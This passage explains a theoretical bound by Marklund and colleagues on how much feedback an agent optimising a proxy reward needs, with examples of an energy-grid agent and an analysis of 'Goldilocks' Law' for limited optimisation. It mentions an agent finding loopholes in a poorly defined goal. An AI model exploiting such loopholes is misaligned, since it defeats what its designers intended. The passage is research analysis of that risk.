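The size of the bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is about 290 megabytes, which would be a lot of human feedback but not an impossible amount. In Marklund and colleagues' example of an AI agent that maintains software for an energy grid, however, describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and there might be billions to describe. For D to reach one terabyte with V at 0.5, v would need nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point.

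The bound also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about any other. Human preferences are much more regular, so Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes belong to known groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. The relevant probability is then the chance of reaching a group rather than a particular outcome.

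They argue that this may not help much, because outcomes in the same group may be attainable in the same environments. If so, reaching the group is no easier than reaching any one of its members. This seems too pessimistic for broad groups. "The lights stay on and nobody tampers with the safety equipment" covers an enormous number of outcomes, and a capable agent could achieve one of them in almost any environment. The difficulty then lies in defining the group so that the agent can't find a loophole, and the bound doesn't measure that difficulty.

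The bound doesn't apply if designers keep updating the objective with fresh judgements, or if they limit the agent's capabilities. In the second case, some limited amount of optimisation beats none, however little information the proxy contains, a result Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. They start from the policies that work best without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward, then let the agent move towards higher proxy scores while penalising it for distance from those policies. A suitable proxy exists as long as some of the starting policies are actually better than others.

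When optimisation begins, true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward across the starting policies. The first small step therefore helps if the proxy has even a slight positive covariance with true reward. Goldilocks' Law doesn't identify such a proxy or show how many more steps are safe. To find out, designers would have to keep sampling true reward as the policy changes.
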